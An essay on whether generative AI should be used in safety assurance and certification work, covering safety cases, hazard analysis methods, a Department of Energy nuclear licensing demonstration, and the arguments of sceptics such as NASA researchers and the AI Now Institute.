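# Deciding Whether to Use Generative AI in Safety Certification and Assurance Work

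## What safety assurance work is and what an error in it does

Safety assurance work is the analysis, argument and review an organisation uses to justify a claim that a system, such as an aircraft, reactor, car or medical device, is acceptably safe. Certification is the formal decision at the end of that work, by a regulator or accredited body, that the system meets the required standard. The work is slow and produces a lot of documentation, and engineers have begun using generative AI for parts of it. Deciding whether they should means weighing the hours an AI draft saves against the harm that follows when a mistake in the draft becomes part of the grounds for calling a system safe.

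### Who does what

In many industries the central document is the safety case, also called an assurance case. The UK Ministry of Defence defines it as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. Because the argument covers only that application and environment, a car can have a sound safety case for public roads but none for a quarry. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the idea to a series of disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

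The organisation that develops the system does most of the assurance work. Its engineers search for ways the system could cause harm, write requirements to prevent that harm, gather evidence that the system meets the requirements (test results, simulations, design reviews), and write the argument that connects the harms, requirements and evidence. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual division of labour, in which the developer prepares the case and reviews it first, and the certification authority decides whether to accept it. An independent assessor who had no part in the design often examines the case between the developer's review and the authority's decision.

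Assessors and regulators know the system less well than the people who built it, and the case they review can be very long. Yu and colleagues mention one for an air traffic control system that ran past 500 pages and cited nearly 400 other documents. They warn that a reviewer who has to find the argument in that much material may end up checking how the case is presented instead of its reasoning.

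### From hazard to safety case

Everything downstream depends on hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. Engineers have several methods for it, and four come up constantly:

- HAZOP (hazard and operability study) takes each function of the system, applies prompts such as "more than intended" or "incorrect direction", and asks what would happen.
- FMEA (failure modes and effects analysis) starts from each part or function, lists the ways it could fail, and follows the effects upwards.
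- A fault tree starts from the accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could produce it.
- STPA (systems-theoretic process analysis) treats the system as a set of controllers giving commands, and looks for circumstances in which giving a command, or failing to give one, would be dangerous.

Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, worked through most of these for a car function that steers continuously to keep the vehicle in its lane. For the HAZOP they listed 24 things the function does and applied seven prompts to them. One of the 24 is calculating how hard to steer to get back on course. Under the prompt "incorrect direction", the car steers clockwise when it should steer counterclockwise, and leaves the lane. This produced 153 malfunctions, of which 113 could lead to a hazard for the vehicle as a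 whole. They note that the list is not exhaustive, since it depends on how they defined the functions and read the prompts, and on the analyst's judgement.

Merging the HAZOP and STPA results left five hazards. The function may steer too little, steer too much, cut out unexpectedly, mishandle the transfer of control between car and driver, or interfere with other systems in the car. Engineers then rate each hazard under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronics. They judge how severe the harm would be, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how easily the driver could avoid the harm, then use a table in the standard to convert the three judgements into a class. The lowest class, QM, means ordinary quality management is enough. The classes above it are A, B, C and D, with D the most demanding. The class passes from the hazard to a safety goal, from the goal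 to detailed requirements (Becker and colleagues derived 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional ones), and from those to tests.

Becker and colleagues stopped short of a safety case. One built on their hazards, cut to four lines, might read:

> **Claim:** The lane-centring function is acceptably safe for ordinary drivers on the roads it is designed for.
> **Argument:** The hazard analysis found five ways the function could endanger people, and the design controls each of them.
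> **Sub-claim for one of the five:** When the function hands steering back, the driver has enough warning to take over.
> **Evidence:** The hazard analysis, the requirements engineers wrote from it, and the results of hand-over tests.

Someone might object that the drivers in the hand-over tests knew a warning was coming. Assurance engineers call this kind of objection a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. A broader defeater for the argument line is that there may be a sixth hazard. No test can settle that, because engineers write the tests from the hazards they have already identified. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, states that nobody can verify before deployment that an analysis has found every failure that could lead to harm.

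### Where generative AI comes in

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or code on request. This section concerns large language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text. These models generate text that is statistically likely given their training data, and *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) points out that the result tends to sound plausible. This can make errors hard to spot in hazard analysis, where a nearly correct entry can read much like a correct one.

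Drafting is the most obvious use. Siddique cites studies in which models wrote fault trees, FMEA tables for cars and HAZOP reports for process plants. The US Federal Aviation Administration also expects AI to generate certification documents, according to its roadmap on AI safety, which is quoted in Graydon and Lehman's *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025). Models can also search, and Viger's *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (2025) describes tools that find the evidence bearing on an argument or the parts of a safety case that a design change affects. Models can translate an informal argument into a formal notation that other software can analyse, or move an analysis from one template to another. They can challenge a finished argument by proposing defeaters. They can also review assurance cases, as four models did when Yu and colleagues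 had them apply established review criteria.

One model could do all of these jobs, so assessing the model alone is of little use. The assessment should cover a use case, meaning one tool applied to one task, at one point in the process, with a stated check on its output. Three use cases serve as examples from here on.

- Use A moves an approved safety analysis into the layout that a licence application requires, as a demonstration in nuclear licensing has already done. The approved original still exists, and a person can compare the two.
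- Use B seeks defeaters in a finished safety case. Engineers have already written the argument, and the model's output is a list of objections for them to accept or dismiss.
- Use C drafts the first hazard list for a new system. Engineers then correct and extend it, and everything later in the process rests on the result.

### What an error does

An error in assurance work harms nobody on the day it happens. It removes a barrier, such as a requirement, test or warning, that would have kept a fault from injuring someone. The system then works as before until the fault occurs, which may take years. Until then, the people who let the error through hear nothing about it, so they have no reason to trust their method less. In ordinary office work, by contrast, a customer or colleague usually complains about a mistake.

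The standard example of a failed safety case is the loss of an RAF Nimrod in 2006, which did not involve AI. The aircraft was on a mission over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe and caught fire in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had written its safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry, concluded that the safety case missed the key dangers. In a later speech to engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the case took four years, cost several hundred thousand pounds, and was signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. He added that it left 40% of the risks open or badly mitigated, including the fatal one, and did not address the lack of fire suppression in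 a bay where fuel and hot pipes lay close together.

Haddon-Cave traced the origins of the fire to design flaws some thirty years old, not to the safety case. But the safety case was the best opportunity to find the danger in time, and once it was complete, everyone had a reason to stop looking.

Errors in assurance work come in three kinds, and they do not cost the same.

False confidence makes a system look safer than it is. In Viger's example, an engineer asks a model whether a car's automated braking is safe at night, and the model answers that it is because of the infrared sensors, which the car doesn't have. An engineer who knows the car will catch that error. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models on 1,000 real hazard cases, reports a less obvious error in its car-industry data. The models sometimes put a hazard in the QM class when certified engineers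 had rated it A, B or C. Such an answer contains no invented facts, but the rating is too low, so every requirement that follows from it will be too weak.

False doubt raises a concern that does not hold. In one SAFARI case, a car has already slowed to 40 km/h and is still slowing as a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead. The engineers judged that a driver could readily avoid the collision and rated the hazard B. The model picked the worst class for controllability, which pushed the rating to D. A manufacturer who accepted the model's rating would spend money on unnecessary protection, but nobody would be less safe. Viger argues that this is the typical failure in use B, because engineers treat a proposed defeater as a question to investigate. False doubts become a bigger problem when there are many of them, though. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases gave trivial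 hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones, and a model that produces hundreds of objections could make that worse.

Omission is the absence of a hazard or objection that ought to be in the output. In another SAFARI case, a car accelerates unexpectedly. The engineers' description puts it on a downhill road, 33 metres behind the vehicle it hits. The model's version has "a straight urban road" and no distance. The slope and the distance both affect whether a driver could stop in time. Like false confidence, an omission makes the system look safer than it is, but the reviewer has no false sentence, such as the one about infrared sensors, to check against the parts list.

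A long and sensible list gives little assurance that nothing is missing. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), the model DeepSeek-V3 lists eight losses that a vehicle braking function could cause, from fatal collisions to warranty claims for worn brakes and environmental damage from spilled fluids. Models from different companies agreed on the substance of such analyses but differed in how many items they listed, and a reader with only one list cannot tell from it what the others contain.

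### One missed hazard, from draft to certificate

Suppose an engineer uses a model to draft the first hazard list for the lane-centring function (use C). The draft lists five hazards: the function steers too little, so the car drifts out of its lane; it steers the car out of the lane; it cuts out because of a fault; it does not release control when the driver takes over; and it interferes with other systems. All five are real hazards, and they are well worded.

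The draft omits the situation in which neither the driver nor the car is steering, which is easy to miss. In the study by Becker and colleagues, the STPA listed it separately and the HAZOP did not, and the analysts decided after discussion that it belonged under the transfer of control between driver and car. It can also arise when every component is working. Some lane-centring functions suspend themselves when the driver touches the brake or uses the turn signal, and manufacturers have no common rule about this. A driver who has just changed cars may brush the brake pedal, assume that the car is still steering, and look away.

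The engineer reviews the draft, improves the wording of one entry and approves it. The team rates five hazards and sets five safety goals. None of the goals calls for alerting the driver when the function suspends itself after a touch of the brake, so the requirements don't include an alert. The test engineers work from the requirements, so no test has the driver brake lightly and then let go of the wheel. The safety case correctly states that the analysis found five hazards and that the design controls each of them.

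The independent assessor traces each listed hazard to its goal, each goal to its requirements, and each requirement to a test result. The assessor finds no gap, because the tracing starts from the list and the omitted hazard is not on it. The regulator accepts the case. The omission is now an escaped error, meaning one that has passed every later check and entered the accepted safety argument.

A second analyst who had not seen the draft and used a different method might have found the hazard, much as the STPA did for Becker and colleagues. Someone looking for defeaters in the finished case might also have asked what happens when each side thinks the other is steering. If neither check finds the hazard, it is first recorded in an accident report.

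## The case for adopting AI tools now, with expert review

Engineers who already use generative AI in assurance work argue that it produces drafts quickly enough to leave experts more time for checking. They don't claim that the drafts are complete. A model can miss a hazard, as an engineer can, so somebody has to check the work of either. Jackson Harter, a computational scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, told Cowboy State Daily, a Wyoming news outlet, that AI gets the work perhaps "between 70 and 90% of the way there". The expert must still review the result and remains responsible for it. Harter's team uses AI to draft regulatory and safety documents, which he said leaves more time to develop and test safety measures.

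### The Department of Energy demonstration

In the United States, the Department of Energy authorises some demonstration reactors, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial ones. Each requires the safety analysis in its own form, so a developer moving from a demonstration to a commercial plant has to rewrite much of it. In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that it had used AI to do this rewriting, working with the Idaho and Argonne national laboratories, Microsoft, and Everstar, which makes the software, Gordian.

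The main input was the preliminary safety analysis of a generic gas-cooled reactor from the department's National Reactor Innovation Center. *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (Nuclear News, 2026) lists two more inputs, a safety analysis for the whole Idaho site and one for a microreactor test project. Gordian also had access to the NRC's document database and federal regulations. For each section, it searches these sources for relevant passages and passes them to a language model, which generates text that cites them. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, reduces invented content because the model has source documents to work from. Experts had also written instructions for each step, which specified what a section must contain and which regulations apply, and required a citation for every statement.

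Gordian produced a 208-page document in about a day, a task the Energy Department says normally takes a team four to six weeks. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* called the document a licence application, but according to Nuclear News it was chapter 5 of one.

The software also flagged information that an NRC application needs but the source documents lacked. A department spokesperson told Nuclear News that it can find inconsistencies between documents that several rounds of human review might miss. A tool that reports missing information is much safer than one that fills the gap with plausible text. Still, these gaps are easier to find than a missing hazard, because software can compare a document against the regulations that set out what an application must contain, and no such list exists for hazards.

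One expert then evaluated the output for accuracy, missing information, consistency, grammar and structure. In its announcement, the department praised the output's "quality, rigor, and depth". The spokesperson told Nuclear News that the expert had described it more modestly, as what one would expect of a "Revision 0", the first issue of an engineering document, which its writers expect to correct. A draft of that quality is a good result for a day's work, and it is enough to support the case for AI drafting.

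The spokesperson also said that Gordian did not always distinguish a parameter's safety limit from its operating range. Suppose a reactor's coolant normally runs between 700 and 750 degrees, and the analysis shows that the fuel is safe up to 900. A draft that gives 900 as the top of the operating range would let the operator run the plant with no margin, creating false confidence while citing a real document and a real number. A draft that gives 750 as the safety limit would create false doubt by making small temperature drifts look like violations. The department announced that the software's output is "computed and verified, not inferred", but this flaw is a reason not to take that literally.

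Neither account reports how many errors the expert found, how many hours the expert spent, or how the output compares with a human-written chapter from the same sources. They also omit the size of the team that would need four to six weeks, so nobody can convert the saving into working hours. The one day covers generation only, not the time experts spent writing the instructions. An organisation could spread that time across many analyses, but would need all of it even to convert one. Without these numbers, the net saving after checking is unknown.

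The department plans to fill some of these gaps. It is developing a scoring scheme to grade Gordian's performance, a second AI system to compare drafts with NRC guidance, and a tool for recording and resolving discrepancies. It also plans a pilot on approved safety analyses. The pilot would match use A more closely than the March demonstration, because a preliminary analysis is incomplete and a reviewer can't treat it as the settled original.

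More developers will soon face this conversion. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that commercial applicants may now reuse analysis and test data from Department of Energy and Department of Defense reactor demonstrations. On 23 November 2026, the NRC followed with guidance that The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) describes as a voluntary roadmap to the requirements for such applications.

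### Use at the plants and at the regulator

Operators of existing reactors have mostly started by using AI for searching and sorting. *Действующие ядерные реакторы США подключили к ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language summary of an IEEE Spectrum article, reports that nearly all of the 94 operating US reactors can now use AI in their work and that most have begun to. One tool is NIVA, a virtual assistant from Atomic Canyon. In August 2026 the company and several industry groups announced that it was available to the whole fleet, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes two parts, one that uses NRC guides and industry standards to answer plain-language questions and one that deals with operating experience, the record of past events at plants.

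Plants also produce a steady flow of condition reports, in which staff record anything that has gone wrong. According to Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*, the problems range from broken office chairs to leaking pipes, and experienced staff spend tens of hours reading and sorting the reports. Idaho National Laboratory built a machine-learning tool, MIRACLE, to analyse them. The vendor Nuclearn (2026) sells software that combines condition reports with sensor data and work history to help engineers diagnose alarms, and says several plants already use it. Sorting errors can be serious, since a leak classed as a minor problem may wait for weeks.

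Reactor developers have gone further. Bill Gates said TerraPower, the reactor company he founded, uses AI to check its plans and designs and to handle paperwork such as NRC permits. Microsoft has worked with the Idaho laboratory on software that generates engineering and safety analysis reports. Axios' *Microsoft, Google and others seek to flip the nuclear-AI script* (2025) quotes a Microsoft representative as saying the software is designed so that a person can review and edit each section.

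Widespread use at plants shows that operators find the tools useful, but it is weaker evidence that the tools can draft good hazard lists or safety arguments. Someone who asks NIVA which rule applies to a pump can check the answer by reading the rule, but no document will show an engineer what is missing from a draft hazard list. Even Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, says that people will have to keep making the decisions about running reactors for the foreseeable future.

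The NRC has moved more cautiously than the industry it regulates. Its internal chatbot, SimplifAI, dates from August 2025. FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) reports that it runs on an OpenAI model, answers from NRC documents instead of the web, and is optional for staff. The agency listed four AI uses in its public inventory when some other departments listed hundreds, though its chief data officer, Basia Sall, said that each entry groups several uses and that most are pilots. She feared that adopting too fast would set the agency back. By June 2026, she said AI was shortening the agency's licensing reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*).

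FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* quotes Caroline Carusone, the agency's chief AI officer, on what the NRC wants from AI. At a public workshop on 15 September 2026, she said she wanted to hear in a year's time that an inspector spent less time on administration, a technical reviewer found relevant information faster, or a new employee could draw on decades of institutional knowledge. She didn't want to report only that the agency had deployed five more tools. She added that none of this may compromise the quality or independence of the agency's decisions. The first two results are easy to time, but she proposed no measure of quality, and an error that got past review wouldn't show up in any of the three results.

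Carusone also wants staff to know when AI is appropriate, how to validate its output and when to overrule it. A new AI strategy is due within months of the workshop but has not yet appeared. The NRC's web page on the subject, updated after the workshop, still lists the *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* of September 2025 as the latest.

### Whose figures these are

Several other numbers circulate in support of adoption. Two come from vendors, and the other two are estimates of what AI could do.

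- Everstar advertises an 80% cut in drafting time for complex submissions such as licence renewals. This is a vendor's claim about its own product.
- Nuclear Engineering International reports that tools from Nuclearn and a partner company cut the time needed to find information by "up to 80%" in a trial for the reactor developer NuScale Power. This figure also comes from the vendor's side.
- The Department of Energy cites a study by its National Reactor Innovation Center, which found that AI could cut both document preparation and regulatory review by as much as 50%.
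- NS Energy's *Unlocking Nuclear’s Potential with AI* reports on a meeting of about 100 experts at Argonne in December 2023. They expected AI to shorten schedules for new clean energy designs by roughly 20%.

An 80% saving on one step of an application is a much smaller saving on the whole. If drafting takes three of every ten hours, cutting drafting time by 80% saves 24% of the total, and any extra checking reduces that. Buyers have also lacked a common way to compare such claims. When Idaho National Laboratory and Atomic Canyon teamed up in September 2025 to work on benchmarks, the announcement, carried in Nuclear News' *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission*, noted that there was no standard measure of quality and reliability for AI products in nuclear plants.

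### Arguments beyond speed

People make the same kinds of error as AI. Engineers wrote the Nimrod safety case without AI, and it missed the fatal danger. An organisation that rejects AI because its drafts contain omissions is therefore holding it to a standard its own staff don't meet. This is a fair point about the burden of proof, but it doesn't show that reviewed AI drafts are as good as reviewed human ones. Testing that would require giving a human team and a model the same sources, putting both drafts through the same review, and counting the errors left in each.

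The case for adoption is strongest when a tool acts as a second reader. Suppose a reviewer overlooks one flaw in five and a tool overlooks one in two. If their misses are unrelated, together they overlook only one in ten, so even a mediocre tool would halve the number of missed flaws. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, in which the agency expects AI to generate certification documents, also identifies an opportunity for AI to offer an "additional perspective" on a system's risks and the measures against them. These are a regulator's plans, however, and not evidence that either use works.

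The arithmetic assumes that the tool does not overlook the same flaws as the reviewer, and that the reviewer reads as carefully with the tool as without it. The first assumption is doubtful if both work from the same incomplete description of the system. Use B comes closest to meeting the second, because people have already written and reviewed the argument before the model proposes any defeaters. In the Department of Energy demonstration, the software wrote first and the expert reviewed its work, so the demonstration's success is little evidence for this argument, apart from the gaps that Gordian flagged in documents people had written.

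Another argument for adopting AI tools now is that experienced staff are leaving. Bradley Crowell, an NRC commissioner, told a congressional hearing in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people and that interns and fellows would replace them. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts. Plant operators are also losing engineers to retirement, and vendors offer their software as a way to keep those engineers' knowledge available. Lauderdale says the purpose is to expand the capacity of the existing workforce.

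The shortage is real, but it also weakens the expert review this position relies on, because an agency that has lost its senior reviewers has fewer people who would notice a safety limit in the wrong column. Supporters answer that drafting takes expert time that would be better spent on review. That is true while the experts are there, but replacing them is harder. Laura de Sousa Oliveira, a chemist at the University of Wyoming who is using AI to model heat in nuclear fuel, told Cowboy State Daily that she wouldn't want students who are still learning the calculations to use it. Her group tests its tools on calculations whose answers it already knows, a check that works far better for calculations than for hazard lists.

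Delay can also make people less safe. The Department of Energy says that repeated manual reviews and minor clerical corrections can stretch licensing over years. Harter notes that nuclear power causes fewer deaths per unit of energy than any other source. If so, holding up a safe reactor for a year over clerical corrections keeps a more dangerous power source running for that year. *Generative AI as a gap filler*, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, describes a related "economic safety gap" in other industries, in which technology develops faster than engineers can assess it and the cost of analysis makes useful products uneconomic. The paper suggests that AI could go well beyond reformatting and help with hazard analysis, safety requirements and test planning, but says that language models must become more reliable first.

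The delay argument is strongest for clerical work, where a shorter process loses nothing. Critics reply that much of the paperwork is safety work, and the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) adds that AI companies are pressing for faster nuclear construction because they want the electricity. Jerrold Vincent, a co-founder of Nuclearn, also names demand from data centres as one reason for the industry's interest in AI. A company's motive is a good reason to ask for evidence from someone who isn't selling the tool, though it doesn't settle whether a given delay protects anyone.

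Independent research on practice is still limited. *Agentic AI in Engineering and Manufacturing* (Edwards, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 30 interviews with large and small firms, AI developers and engineering software vendors. It found that the near-term gains are mostly in structured, repetitive work and in pulling together large amounts of data. That fits use A and the search tools better than use C, although the study covered engineering in general, not safety assurance.

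In *Preliminary Findings of Practitioner’s Perspectives on AI Adoption in Engineering Processes*, O’Neil, Lock and colleagues (2025) studied how engineers in the UK and the US see the adoption of AI in engineering processes, including generative AI in safety-critical work. They presented selected findings to the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium in 2026. They conclude that suitable uses may improve what engineers can do, but early adopters have already met many obstacles. They want safety engineers to learn how to assess a proposed use before their organisation adopts it.

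## The case that the tools have not been shown fit for this work

Sceptics accept that generative AI writes assurance documents quickly, but they doubt that writing was ever the hard part. They want evidence that engineers who start from AI drafts understand their systems as well as engineers who don't. Most of these sceptics are assurance specialists. Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman work on safety-critical avionics at NASA's Langley Research Center. Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf wrote the AI Now Institute's report on AI and nuclear regulation. Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, shares some of these doubts but also builds software that assembles safety cases automatically.

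### The NASA review

Graydon and Lehman noticed "some buzz" about AI in certification and looked for science behind it. They found 14 works on language models and assurance arguments: four workshop papers, four preprints, three conference papers, two theses and a position paper. Seven proposed using models to write arguments or parts of them, six to suggest defeaters, and four to translate arguments into a formal notation, with some proposing more than one use.

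Only eight of the 14 described a test of whether the idea works. Some tested a model on notation rules that anyone can look up online, and others checked whether it could reproduce small published examples, which may have been in its training data. Graydon and Lehman found no evidence of an ability that carries over to full safety arguments in any domain, and they call the tools "experimental". Their judgement covers what researchers had shown by early 2025 and doesn't rule out that the tools work well.

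Sceptics want the tools compared with all the relevant alternatives, and an unaided engineer is only one of those. A method is good enough if it does at least as well as the alternatives. If a model has absorbed common patterns of argument or common defeaters, an organisation could instead give its engineers a catalogue of the patterns or a checklist of the defeaters, which might do the same job. According to Guerra and Khlaaf, who draw on the full NASA report, none of the works compared the costs of different methods or measured how well people supervise the output.

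Saving money was a motive in six of the 14 works. Graydon and Lehman reply that assurance is expensive because people must gather data and think about it, and that the thinking cannot be automated. That leaves "some typing" to save, which they doubt is worth a risk to safety. The Department of Energy's demonstration somewhat weakens this reply, since Gordian appears to have saved weeks of typing, though nobody knows how much of the saved time was spent on checking.

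Better results were a motive in 12 of the works, usually because people make mistakes. Graydon and Lehman answer that people stay in the process whatever the model does. A model anywhere in the chain from hazard analysis to safety argument gives them a different job, oversight, and what matters is how well the whole chain performs. Working through it, they arrived at 14 questions about what a model would change:

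- **The system:** its design, and the oversight of that design.
- **The evidence:** the quality of what the argument cites, whether authors see that a quirk of the system calls for different evidence, whether they notice evidence against their claims, and whether they look for more when they need it or could get it.
- **The reasoning:** whether it follows best practice, whether it goes to the right depth, and whether authors notice counterarguments.
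- **The readers:** how readable the argument is, how readable its text is, how familiar it looks to them, and how well they assess it.
- **The cost:** the total cost of certification.

The way someone writes a safety argument can affect the design of the system. Suppose an engineer writing the safety case for the lane-centring function has to show that the driver gets enough warning to take over. When she tries to state how much warning, she discovers that the car gives none after a light touch of the brake, and she goes back to the designers. A model could write a fluent paragraph about warnings instead, and nobody would go back. Most of the 14 questions, like this one, concern what people do differently when they use a model, so a test of the model alone can't answer them.

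### Understanding as the product

*People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025) distinguishes the struggle that makes a safety case good from the struggle people have to overcome to produce one. Working out how a system behaves and how it could fail is productive struggle. Fighting with long documents is inefficient, and automating it is a gain. People can also struggle and still produce a bad case, as happened with the Nimrod. Bloomfield asked his audience why he had preferred the "worse" safety report. His distinction suggests that he may have done so because people who know their system can write a rough report, while people who don't can write a polished one.

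Bloomfield, Guerra and Khlaaf all appeal to FP.4, a principle of British nuclear regulation that requires the organisation responsible for a site to "demonstrate effective understanding and control of the hazards". On this view, a safety case has failed if somebody else could have written it without the organisation learning anything, even if every sentence in it is true.

In *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens* (2026), Rob Alexander, a senior lecturer at the University of York, extends the point to all of safety engineering. Alexander argues that activities such as hazard analysis are valuable because they discover things people didn't know. The hazard lists, fault trees and safety case documents they produce "are not the point", and some outputs, such as the overall probability at the top of a fault tree, are doubtful in themselves. The value is the insight the engineers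 gain. That insight depends more on how they worked than on what they produced, and nobody can judge it from the result alone. If one company's engineers spend three weeks on a hazard list and another company's model generates an identical list in a minute, the two companies are not equally well prepared. Alexander allows that generative AI may help with such work, if people approach it "with great caution".

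Guerra and Khlaaf apply the same reasoning to nuclear licensing, and they argue that AI companies have mistaken licensing for paperwork. Their example is a Microsoft proposal in which the user asks a model to describe an image of an intake well from a licence renewal application. They say anyone who needed that help would be unqualified to work on a licence. A vendor's demonstration like this is weak evidence of how experts use these tools, though it is better evidence of how the vendor understood licensing work. In the Department of Energy's trial, an expert did review the output.

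Both support nuclear energy. In the AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants*, Guerra says nuclear energy is "safe because we make it safe", by spending a lot of time on licensing and on learning from what goes wrong. The policy they have inspired is much stricter than NASA's "experimental". The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls on the US government to prohibit generative AI in nuclear permitting altogether.

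### The shared argument, premise by premise

None of these writers sets out the whole argument in one place, but their points fit together as follows:

1. The purpose of assurance work is that the people responsible for a system understand its dangers and control them. The documents record that understanding.
2. People gain much of the understanding by doing the analysis and writing the argument themselves.
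3. Checking a model's draft does not give them the same understanding.
4. Nobody can tell from the finished document whether the people behind it have the understanding.
5. Anyone who wants to change the process must show that the new one is at least as good, and nobody has shown this for generative AI.

The conclusion is that organisations should not yet rely on generative AI for assurance work.

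The principle behind premise 1 requires both control and understanding, and it is possible to have one without the other. If a model proposes a hazard that nobody had thought of and the designers add an alarm, the alarm protects drivers no matter where the idea came from. A sceptic can answer, rightly it seems, that somebody has to understand the hazard to design a good alarm, and to defend it years later when a redesign makes it look unnecessary. But engineers can come to understand a hazard that someone else found, so premise 1 alone only requires them to understand every entry on the list, and premise 2 is needed to show that they should have written the entries themselves.

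Premise 2, that people learn by doing the work, applies best to use C. The analysts in the lane-centring study had to discuss where the case of nobody steering belonged, and anyone in that discussion would have learned more about how a handover goes wrong. When a model writes the draft, analysts miss that discussion, whether the draft puts the case under a heading or omits it.

The premise still applies to use A, but with much less force, because the engineers did their learning when they wrote the approved analysis. In listing doubts about his own automation, Bloomfield notes that editorial problems can lead to "Eureka moments". An engineer who retypes a coolant temperature may notice that it is a safety limit and not part of the operating range, a distinction that Gordian sometimes missed. A reviewer who compares the new layout with the original can recover most of what is lost, so this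 is a reason to keep the comparison rather than to retype everything by hand.

The sceptics disagree among themselves about Use B. Bloomfield hypothesises that searching for defeaters builds understanding and that a model can be a colleague in the search. He had ChatGPT and Gemini Pro extract the claims from a project report and propose defeaters. Refining the prompts helped him to be clear, and the differences between the two lists exposed different assumptions about what the argument covered. But he also found the exercise "somewhat addictive", and it could displace actual thinking. The number of objections could swamp a reviewer, and the search missed the defeater he considered most important, although it found the general class that defeater belongs to. This is one expert's account of his own experience, but he has no obvious reason to exaggerate in either direction.

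Graydon and Lehman also ask whether a defeater search in use B adds to the hazard analysis or replaces it. Some published examples of defeaters are ordinary failure conditions, such as a loss of power, that a hazard analysis should already contain. If a manager cuts the hazard analysis short because a model will look for defeaters later, use B takes on all the problems of use C.

Premise 3, that checking is no substitute for doing, has the least evidence behind it. Graydon and Lehman say that supervision is a different task and that nobody knows how well people do it. They warn in the full report, as quoted by Guerra and Khlaaf, that the change "might set the human up to fail", and they rightly ask for experiments on human performance. Guerra and Khlaaf are more confident. They expect automation bias, the tendency to accept a suggestion and search less for what it missed, to make ordinary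 review ineffective, and they think that review careful enough to counter it would probably take longer than writing the document unaided. Their evidence on time is a trial by the research organisation METR in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower. Programmers using the tools of early 2025 are a distant analogy for engineers converting a safety analysis. The prediction about time could easily be true of use C, where checking properly means redoing the search for hazards, and false of use A.

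Premise 4, that a document doesn't reveal its authors' understanding, is also true of documents that people write. The natural remedy is for an assessor to question the engineers with the safety case closed, asking, for example, what happens when a driver brushes the brake pedal and then lets go of the wheel. Engineers who understand the function will answer well whoever wrote the first draft, but those who only approved the text may not. This would take little effort to try, and it would test the engineers' understanding, which is what concerns the sceptics.

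Premise 5 puts the burden of proof on the people who want the change. That is reasonable in a field where errors stay hidden for years, but it supports different conclusions for different uses. Parasoft, which sells software testing tools, replied to the NASA review that models are useful for drafting compliance evidence as long as engineers constrain them to verifiable sources. This is a fair answer for use A, where the source is an approved analysis. It doesn't help with use C, because a hazard can be missing from all the sources even if they are all genuine.

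The call for a ban is harder to defend on this premise. A lack of evidence that a tool works is a good reason to run trials before relying on it, and a ban on any use in permitting would get in the way of trials such as the Department of Energy's planned pilot on approved analyses. Guerra and Khlaaf would say that a real licence application should not be used for an experiment, but a team could convert an application that a regulator has already decided and count the errors without affecting a reactor.

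### Templates, consultants and copied cases

Engineers took shortcuts long before language models existed, and an argument that forbade all of them would prove too much.

Templates are mostly acceptable. Graydon and Lehman recommend argument patterns and checklists as alternatives to AI, so they must think some borrowed structure is harmless. A checklist may include the question "could each side believe the other is steering?", but the engineer still has to find the answer. A generative model supplies a plausible answer along with the question, and the engineer may accept both.

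Consultants pose a harder problem for the sceptics. A consultant who writes a company's safety case learns a great deal about the system and then leaves. FP.4 requires the organisation that runs the site to have that understanding itself, so premises 1 to 4 apply nearly as well to an outsourced safety case as to a generated one. The one difference in the consultant's favour is that an assessor can ask why the safety case treats a hazard as minor, and the consultant can remember the reason or admit to not having one. A model asked the same question will generate a reason that may have played no part in producing the text.

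An engineer who takes the safety case for last year's model, changes the names and updates the test results learns no more than one who approves an AI draft. Sceptics can accept this, since they would call both bad practice, but it affects what they can demand under premise 5. Graydon and Lehman's standard is the relevant alternative. In a company that has copied its safety cases for a decade, that alternative is copying, so a fairly poor tool could pass their test because the company's existing practice is poor.

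### What a better model would change

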